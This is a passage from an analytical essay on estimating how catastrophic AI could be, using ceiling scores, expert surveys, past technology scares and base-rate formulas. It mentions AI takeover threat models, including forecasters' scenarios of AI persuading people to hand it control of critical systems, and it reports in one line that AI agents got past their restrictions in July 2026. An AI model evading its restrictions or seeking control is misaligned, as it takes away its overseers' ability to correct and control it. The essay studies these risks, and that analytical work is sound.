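The probabilities alone don't set a ceiling either, because the ceiling depends on the minimum probability the coder chooses. If she counts any toll with at least a 1% chance by 2100, AI reaches 9.9 on the AI experts' figures but only between 8.9 and 9.9 on the superforecasters'. With a minimum of 0.1%, AI reaches 9.9 for both groups, while nuclear weapons do so only for the nuclear experts. At 0.01%, every row of the table scores 9.9, so the score no longer separates AI from its anchors.

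The ratio also changes with the date. For AI, the superforecasters' answers give 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, presumably because they expected later systems to be more capable. If a coder looking only ten years ahead used the 2100 figure, she would be relying on a judgement about the AI of the 2090s.

### Newer panels

Both studies predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they reflect opinions about much weaker systems. The most direct update is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected in May and June 2026. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI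 catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

Those two figures are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in 2022, which suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about how capable AI would become. That can't have been their only disagreement, because they still differed in a survey after the tournament that had them assume AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the AI experts put it at 6%.

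The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. The institute used each expert's answers to calculate AI's share of the total risk, and the median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. These shares compare AI with all other dangers combined, but only by probability. The answers include no extinction figure, so they can't be used to update the ratio. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths (a score of 1.7) or $100 billion in damage.

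AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

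A coder can't convert the AI Impacts figure into a death toll, because someone who expects AI to take control without killing anyone would give the same answer as someone who expects extinction. The figure is at most evidence for the separate loss-of-control mark. The same respondents seemed to worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. About 70% rated dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

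### Who answers, and what the question asks

Only 5% of the eligible researchers answered the 2022 NLP survey. If all the non-respondents disagreed with the nuclear statement, the true share in agreement would be about 2%, and if they all agreed, it would be about 97%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the sample can't rule them out. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 10%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Inviting everyone who published at six leading venues is certainly better than relying on volunteers from social media, but Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at those venues.

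Recruitment can matter more than response rates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5% in 2023. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

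Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median probability of extinction was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used different examples and asked for odds. Wording affects experts' answers too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

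A rating of "plausible" isn't much help unless the question specifies a death toll. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. This figure isn't comparable to the 36% in 2022, because a "major risk" could be anything from mass fraud to extinction.

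Other questions fix the death toll and ask only for its probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. This fivefold increase is important for policy, but a coder can't infer from it how severe the worst epidemic AI could help cause would be.

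### Ratings that repeat a person's probability of doom

A person who already expects AI to kill everyone will rate its worst case as extinction. That rating adds no information to the person's probability of doom, and a forecast that uses both counts one opinion twice. The ratio is meant to prevent this by removing the likelihood of the event, but the ratio and the probability seem to rise and fall together. For both AI and nuclear weapons, the experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than the superforecasters and had higher ratios. The fifth of each group who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities for AI and had lower ratios, at 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts.

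The pattern is stronger among people chosen for their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned about AI or sceptical of the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The groups gave chances of 32% and 1%, respectively, for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The estimate for existential catastrophe was therefore about 60% of the estimate for mass death in the concerned group, and 12% among the sceptics.

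People who have good reasons to think AI would be hard to stop should expect catastrophes to be both more likely and worse, which could justify the pattern. General pessimism would produce the same pattern, much as dread may influence lay people's ratings of catastrophic potential. In the NLP survey, 46% of women and 53% of people from under-represented minorities agreed with the nuclear statement. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may reflect doubt about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, which is separate from how destructive the technology could be.

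Track records don't show whom to trust either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's check of the tournament's short-term questions, found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### When to use the ratings and how widely to spread them

A coder should first score AI from written pathways, once with the disputed steps and once without them. She should then use expert ratings only to decide how much weight to give each score. The survey question must name a death toll or an anchor, and it must leave out harms she records elsewhere, such as loss of control. The nuclear statement from 2022 is old but meets these requirements, while the AI Impacts question does not. If she took her probability of catastrophe from a survey, she should use a different survey here.

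The pathways should determine the ends of the range, regardless of how many experts agree. The division of weight between those ends should vary by at least as much as experts and superforecasters differ on the same question. In the 2022 tournament, they differed by a factor of about six on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Applying that factor to the 36% from the NLP survey is a rough method, but the factor comes from an observed disagreement. Dividing and multiplying the odds of 36 to 64 by six gives a range of about 9% to 77%.

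With the e^(−d) rule and a nuclear score of 9.2, the nuclear case has a similarity weight of 0.50 if AI scores 9.9 and 0.003 if it scores 3.5. The average similarity weight is about 0.05 if the higher AI score gets 9% of the weight and about 0.38 if it gets 77%. The forecaster should run the calculation with both averages, and again with 0.003 and 0.50 to show the results if one side is right.

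## Checking the AI score for circular reasoning

A score for AI is circular if the coder has already built into it the answer that the forecaster hopes to get from it. Critics who call a score circular may mean that the definition of the ceiling settles the forecast, that the coder took the score from someone's probability of doom, or that the coder chose the comparison cases to fit the score. A score can be circular in one of these ways without being circular in the others.

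### When the definition settles the forecast

A global catastrophe scores at least 8.9, so if AI's true ceiling is lower than that, the probability that AI causes one is zero, regardless of how many past cases are counted. A forecaster who accepts the sceptical score of 3.5 and then reports that AI cannot cause a catastrophe has only restated the score.

A score above T allows any probability up to 1, so two people who agree on 9.9 can still disagree completely about the forecast. A low score, however, settles that dispute before anyone has looked at the data.

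The zero follows only if the score is the true upper limit on harm. Specialists may have missed a pathway to greater harm, as they mostly missed the risk of famine after a nuclear war until the 1980s.

To check whether the forecast is zero by definition, a reviewer can ask what observation would raise it. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor for the evidence, so a forecaster who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever she sees. If an AI system killed 100 million people next year, she would still have to say that the next event could not kill 800 million.

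### When the score comes from a probability of doom

Suppose one coder expects AI to kill everyone and therefore scores it 9.9. Another has noticed that AI has killed hardly anyone, expects this to continue and scores it 3.5. Both want to know how often comparable technologies have killed at least 100,000 people in one chain of events. They use two past cases: nuclear weapons, which have done so and score 9.2, and civil reactors, which have not and score 3.5. The e^(−d) rule gives these results:

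| | AI scored 9.9 | AI scored 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of nuclear weapons | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Weight of civil reactors | 0.002 | 1 |
| Weighted base rate | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Each coder's score is her initial belief written to one decimal place. Both coders used the same history, but it had almost no influence on either score.

The second coder gives AI a low score because it has done little harm so far. People seldom accuse her of circular reasoning because AI's clean record looks like data, though it is data only about realised harm. She uses that record twice, first to predict little future harm and then to choose mild technologies for comparison, which confirm her prediction. A low score based on AI's harmless past is therefore as open to the charge of circular reasoning as a high score based on a probability of doom.

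The sceptical score of 3.5 avoids the crudest form of circular reasoning, since it comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with reactors. But the comparison depends on their judgement that people will keep control of what AI can affect, which is also a main reason they expect little harm. A forecaster who takes both the score and the forecast from them is therefore relying on a single opinion.

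A reviewer can test whether a coder based her score on a probability by changing the probability and leaving the pathway alone. She did if she would lower her 9.9 on hearing that superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance, but not if she would change it only on hearing that some step in the pathway cannot happen.

### When the cases match because someone chose them to

A coder who has scored AI 9.9 may compare it only with nuclear weapons, pathogens and nerve gas, find that governments treated these as very dangerous, and conclude that AI is very dangerous too. A coder who has scored it 3.5 can use the same circular reasoning to conclude that AI is much less dangerous, by comparing it only with lifts and microwave ovens.

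Similarity weights also favour cases that match the score, but they do so explicitly. This is legitimate when the outcome is something other than harm. For example, a forecaster can check whether governments restrained high-ceiling technologies more often than others, and could find that they did not. In the table above, however, the outcome was a level of harm, so weighting by the ceiling was bound to push the base rate towards one extreme or the other.

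The length of the list matters as well as its contents. One of the classes that Freitas-Groff tried was inventions that seemed threatening when they appeared. None of them caused human extinction, so he began with a standard statistical assumption, equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is:

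p = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff's estimates ran from 0.61% to 6.33%, roughly what the formula gives for lists of 81 and 7 entries. Dividing the same history into more entries makes the next invention appear safer. He warns that the choice of "threatening" inventions is subjective and that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

A coder can guard against the charge that she selected cases to fit her score by writing down the list of cases before she scores AI. If she has already scored it, someone who disagrees with her can draw up a second list, and she can run the calculation on both.

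### Three replies, and the charges they leave standing

Defenders of a high score usually reply that possibility and probability are different quantities. This answers the definition charge for scores above T, but not for scores below T, where impossibility does determine the probability. It also doesn't answer the source charge, because a coder who knows that the two quantities differ could still have copied one from the other.

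Another reply is that the ceiling can rest on evidence independent of the forecast. Anyone can look up the number of warheads or the warming effect of an industrial gas without having a view on AI. RAND's sceptical team relied on such facts when it could not rule out pathogens or gases as routes to extinction. Such evidence answers the source charge for the physical part of a pathway. It is weaker for the steps that concern AI itself, such as whether a system would have a lethal objective, because the people who write about those steps often also give high probabilities. The selection charge still stands, because even a well-sourced 9.9 can accompany a hand-picked list of cases.

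The forecaster can also enter an uncertain ceiling as a distribution, with some weight on each possible score, so that a low score at one end of the range no longer makes the whole calculation return zero. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats the probability of catastrophe in a similar way. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty in each step spans several powers of ten, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. A distribution answers the definition charge against low scores. But if the forecaster chooses the weights to agree with her probability of doom, the source charge applies to them as it did to the single score.

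### Yudkowsky's complaint and reference-class tennis

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they start from the record of similar cases and set aside the details of the case at hand. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complains that people use the phrase to end arguments that ought to continue. He accepts that the method works for the kind of problem it was developed for. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too, so their past record would have given a more accurate prediction.

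He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The next essay resembles the past ones as much as they resemble one another, and much the same causes are at work each time. He denies that this holds for self-improving AI. One contributor to the same website had classed the expectation of such AI with beliefs in a coming new world, given that class a success rate of 0%, and treated the question as closed.

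The economist Robin Hanson had used a different reference class, consisting of the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought faster growth than the one before, and he extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky says that if he had to argue from a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects continuity will look foolish. He objects to this "reference-class tennis" because, whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class and not the others.

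Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. He sees the outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, and thinks it is useful to ask how well grounded each side's abstractions are. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson does not usually try to stop debate, but maintained that one of his posts had. Freitas-Groff's reply to the complaint is that a reference class should begin a conversation. That seems right as a rule, but people can still misuse a number to end one. A ceiling score with a written pathway is harder to misuse this way than a bare frequency, because a critic can attack a specific step.

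The scores also allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's condition that the old cases be as similar to each other as they are to the new one. On the ceiling alone, nuclear and biological weapons are 0.9 points apart. If AI scores 9.9, it is 0.7 points from nuclear weapons and 1.6 from biological ones, so it roughly belongs with them. If AI scores 3.5, the distances are 5.7 and 4.8, and it clearly doesn't. But Yudkowsky's objection is mostly about AI's ability to improve itself, which neither weapon has. Scoring that ability as well would put AI far from every past case, whatever its ceiling.

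Another comment below the essay makes the charge of swapping classes more precise. It argues that people search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then hide the inside reasoning that led them to it by calling the result an outside view. Scoring attributes partly answers this charge because it shows each side's choices. But both sides can then swap attributes instead, so they can be held to their choices only if they publish their list of attributes before they calculate.

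### Whether probabilities of extinction can support a score

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for forecasts of extinction from AI.

A forecaster can argue from past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, but that is accurate enough for their business. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

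A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often asteroids of that size hit Earth. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

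That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish from zero on the published graph. The gap is at least a factor of 100. The forecasters' written reasons included AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems, and AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they do not think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

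They argue that a good track record would not help, because it cannot reveal that someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ only on the 1% of events that have a true probability below ε = 0.01. On those events, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is of the order of ε, so averaged over all events it is of the order of ε². Chance shifts an average over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). For the advantage to stand out from this noise, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common measure, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

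Those enormous numbers apply only when F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation shows that roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. No forecaster answers that many either, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

This argument considerably strengthens the source charge. If nobody can tell whether a probability of doom is too high by a factor of 100, a ceiling based on that probability has no better support. The argument does not weaken a ceiling based on a pathway, because that ceiling makes no claim about frequency. It also weakens the sceptical score, because if deadly accidents are no evidence about losing control of AI, neither are reactor accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow qualitative insights from past technologies, but those can't justify a numerical score of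 3.5.

A reader replied below the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They partly anticipated the objection in a footnote, which places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. A person can accept that principle without believing that the risk is small.

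A researcher quoted in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests a more practical approach, starting with the decision. If a government would act at any probability above 0.1%, it does not need to know whether the figure is 1% or 10%. Even an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 100 can be enough to make a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Often the range crosses the threshold, and in those cases Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds.

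### Scoring the past without knowing the outcome

Even if a coder passes all of these tests, her comparison is unfair. Specialists have had decades to correct the scores of older technologies, removing dangers that turned out to be imaginary and adding some that nobody had thought of. They have only begun to do this for AI. A fair comparison would score a past technology as it looked when people understood it about as well as they now understand AI.

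Three technologies suit the exercise, because specialists in each feared something close to the worst.

### The atomic bomb and the burning of the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build atomic bombs. Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if the explosion made the air hot enough for fusion, that energy might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. The physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

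J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke date the trip to 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates it to July 1943. In a Web of Stories interview, Teller recalled that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it a main argument for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work.

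Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that he had found it "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also reports that the possibility didn't cross Bethe's mind at the first test, in July 1945, when he was worried that the part he had helped to design would fail. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not strictly have called ignition impossible.

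Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. They compared how fast fusion would produce energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor, and a fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1.

Wherever the three men were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that each fusion releases the most energy possible. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it was that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. They still asked for further work because the argument was complicated and no experiments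 supported it.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, later noted that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted them. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

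A coder in the summer of 1942 would have scored the bomb at 9.9 with the disputed step. Without it, the worst case would have been the destruction of one city, which scores about 5.5 on today's population. She could have dropped the higher score by 1946, and by the mid-1950s she would have had measurements to justify doing so. Yet the upper score for nuclear weapons today is 9.8, because soot could cause a famine, which nobody at Berkeley seems to have considered. If the soot calculations hold, anyone who took the end of the ignition scare as proof that these weapons could not threaten most of humanity would have been wrong, even though the air would not ignite.

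The episode also produced a probability with no calculation behind it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote, after talking to Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her text. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley still cited the number in a warning about nuclear explosions, although its only source was Buck's magazine article.

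### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that if the bacteria escaped, they might settle in people's intestines, spread from person to person and cause cancer. Others worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

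Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of work, a request that showed restraint as well as fear. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work might resume, and they agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment.

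No calculation like Bethe's could give the probability that a gut bacterium would spread a tumour virus, so the participants had to rank the dangers by judgement. Better evidence followed over the next few years. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly outside the laboratory, into an epidemic germ. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health then tried something close to the feared experiment by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The institutes began to relax their rules in 1979, and laboratories have since done this kind of work on an enormous scale without an epidemic.

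In 1974 the score without disputed steps would have been about 1 at most, for a handful of infected laboratory workers. With the disputed steps included, it would have had no clear upper limit below 9.9, because nobody had published a death toll. Many of the cancers, though, would have appeared too late to count in a ten-year window. Testing did not bear out the particular pathway that frightened Berg's colleagues. But the organisers at Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the same techniques now support the disputed score of 9.0, which is for deliberate use of a modified virus rather than the accident people feared in 1974.

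### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* describes molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that such machines, if they could live on ordinary matter, might multiply until they consumed every living thing. People came to call this "grey goo".

Drexler illustrated the danger with a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours the population has doubled 36 times, to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the replicators would outweigh the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes growth without limits, and Drexler himself said the chemicals needed to build them would run out long before then.

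In 2000 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher (not the Freitas-Groff who collected reference classes), calculated how heat would limit machines that break down living matter, since they must warm their surroundings. Machines slow enough to warm the world by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish, and people could detect faster ones sooner. By his calculation, the disaster was possible, but people would have time to respond.

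The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, disputed an earlier step, arguing in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its fingers would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without fingers. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence that anyone could make such machines in the foreseeable future. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with molecular machines would not require free-living replicators, and that nobody was likely to build one by accident.

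No experiment ever settled the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. Interest faded because nobody built the machines. A coder in 1986 who accepted the disputed steps could have scored the machines 9.9, but the rule to count only what might exist within ten years would probably have ruled that score out. Researchers at IBM did not arrange individual atoms to spell the company's name until 1989. The ten-year rule would have given the right answer here without anyone having to settle the chemistry. It would not exclude AI so easily, because AI systems already exist and improve from month to month.

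### What survivors can observe

All three technologies could have scored 9.9 at some early date, and none of the feared events happened. This does not prove that early scores of 9.9 are false alarms, or that AI's is one.

Part of the trouble is that people remember these cases as scares. A fair list would include technologies that looked harmless but were not. Chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans in the mid-20th century, seemed ideally safe because they are neither flammable nor poisonous. Chemists did not show that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. A coder in 1935 would have scored them near zero, making the opposite error by underestimating their harm.

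Even a complete list of inventions could not include one that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose three inventions had each had a 50% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had a 1 in 8 chance of surviving all three, but any coder who lived to count them would find three harmless inventions. She would find the same if the chances had been zero. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can infer from her own survival. Some think it does provide evidence of safety, but it is poor evidence that there was never any danger.

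The problem doesn't affect all evidence of safety. Survivors can observe a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or a laboratory accident that kills 50 people, so the absence of such events from the record is evidence about how likely they are. Other evidence doesn't depend on survival. We can believe that a nuclear bomb cannot ignite the air because physicists measured how readily nitrogen fuses, and that measurement would be just as convincing if nobody had ever exploded a bomb.

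The fears also ended for different reasons. A calculation and then a measurement ended the fear of ignition, while experiments and long experience ended the fear of the cancer-carrying bacterium. Nobody has ruled out the replicators, but they never arrived. AI's disputed steps look most like those of recombinant DNA. Researchers can test some of them, such as whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory or whether agents get past their restrictions, but no single equation covers the rest. Some of the evidence has been less reassuring than the recombinant DNA evidence of the late 1970s, since agents did get past their restrictions in July 2026.

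### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a finished score for AI can run these checks without redoing the work:

- **Source.** Ask where each end of the range comes from. "A RAND study of industrial gases" is an answer that someone can look up. "Most experts are worried" is a probability of doom in disguise, and "nothing has gone wrong so far" is realised harm.
- **The finding that would change it.** For ignition it was the rate at which nitrogen fuses. For AI's upper score it might be proof that AI adds nothing to what people can already do with pathogens, and for the sceptical score it might be an agent that took control of a chemical plant. A coder who can name no such finding has scored a conviction.
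- **Swapped probability.** Tell the coder to assume that the chance of catastrophe is ten times higher, then ten times lower. The score should not move.
- **Dates.** Check that the coder wrote down the list of past cases before she scored AI. Failing that, remove each case in turn and see whether one of them carries the result.
- **Outcome.** Make sure that the outcome in the forecast is not another measure of harm, since the ceiling would then be on both sides of the calculation.
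- **Hindsight.** Ask for at least one past technology scored only from documents of its own time. If that score is far from the modern one, AI's range should be at least as wide as the gap.

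## Turning the score into a base rate for catastrophe

A ceiling score gives the size of the worst plausible event but not its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI might do so, but its scores have no calibrated link to the probability of a catastrophe. Creating that link would require an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence. The obvious evidence is the record of past technologies, but none of them has killed a tenth of humanity in one event, so any average across them gives a rate of zero. To get a usable figure, a forecaster needs other kinds of cases or a starting belief about the rate.

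### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff used both in his 2023 study, where his estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years of AI surpassing humans.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
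| Threatening inventions | Inventions that caused human extinction (none so far) | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems in cars, drugs and meat | Nearly 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | Deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats | Published estimates for asteroids, biological attacks and others | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

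He gives the species class the most weight because people already argue that AI could do to humans what humans did to other animals. About half of the world's large animal species died out as humans spread. Much of the range in that row comes from deciding which species count as newly capable. If humans are the only case, the rate is 50%. It falls to about 6% if all eight species of great ape count, since the other seven wiped out no species as far as he knows, and to 0.1% if all 450 or so primate species count.

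Those extinctions took thousands of years. Freitas-Groff therefore gives half the weight to the possibility that AI acts no faster than a new species, which would mean almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gives the other half to the possibility that AI's pace depends on how much computation it does, in which case all of the extinctions could happen within that time. If the analogy holds at all, AI would also do more harm by arriving suddenly than gradually. Freitas-Groff notes that humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

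How he combines the five classes matters as much as the classes themselves. Their ordinary average is about 3.8%, while their geometric mean, which gives more influence to the very small estimates, is about 0.03%. Choosing the wrong average could therefore make the result wrong by a factor of more than 100, even if every number in the study is right. In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freitas-Groff said that his final estimates were higher than these starting points.

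His estimates for control are much higher than those for extinction. On average, the classes suggest that AI would come to control 16% to 26% of the resources now available to humans, with a full range of 5% to 60%. This is the closest estimate to a base rate for the separate loss-of-control mark, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing because, as he explained in the same replies, people might still decide what the AI does with those resources and so keep their autonomy.

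### Extrapolating from AI incidents

A forecaster might prefer to start with the harm AI has already done. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the deaths recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and used the curves to estimate the yearly chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people. The normal and lognormal curves gave a chance of zero or one too small to register. A Pareto curve, which has a heavy tail, gave about 2 in 100,000 when he counted only direct deaths, and about 1 in 10,000 when he also counted indirect deaths and people whom AI had helped to repress.

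He distrusts all of these figures. He had at most a few dozen fatal incidents to work with, or fewer than ten by a more reasonable count, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The results also contradicted each other. The chance of 8 billion deaths in a single year came out higher than the chance from every AI company since 1982 combined, which he attributes to a fluke of the fitting. The method also assumes that future systems will do harm in the same way as today's, with large-scale harm simply being rarer. He doesn't believe this, and expects more capable systems to be more dangerous.

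Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 new incidents in the same database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But many more incidents would not help much without a record of how bad each one was. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on 1,498 incidents from a tracker at MIT, which rates severity on an ordered scale. The ratings show which incidents were worse but not how many times worse, so they don't provide death tolls to fit a curve to. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of self-driving vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor. Even well-known fatal crashes, such as the Uber death in 2018, were not rated severe.

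A long list of small incidents could also mislead readers about the largest ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might cover AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses grow. If so, the average incident could keep getting milder while the worst become more dangerous.

### A rule for things that have never happened

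Freitas-Groff's estimates for threatening inventions use a rule that gives a figure above zero even when nothing has gone wrong. The rule starts with a prior, a belief about the rate before looking at any cases. The beta distribution is a convenient way to write a prior. For an unknown rate p, Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a / (a + b).

Each case in which the outcome occurred multiplies the density by p, and each case in which it did not multiplies it by 1−p. After k occurrences in n cases, the belief is therefore Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimate for the next case is:

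(a + k) / (a + b + n)

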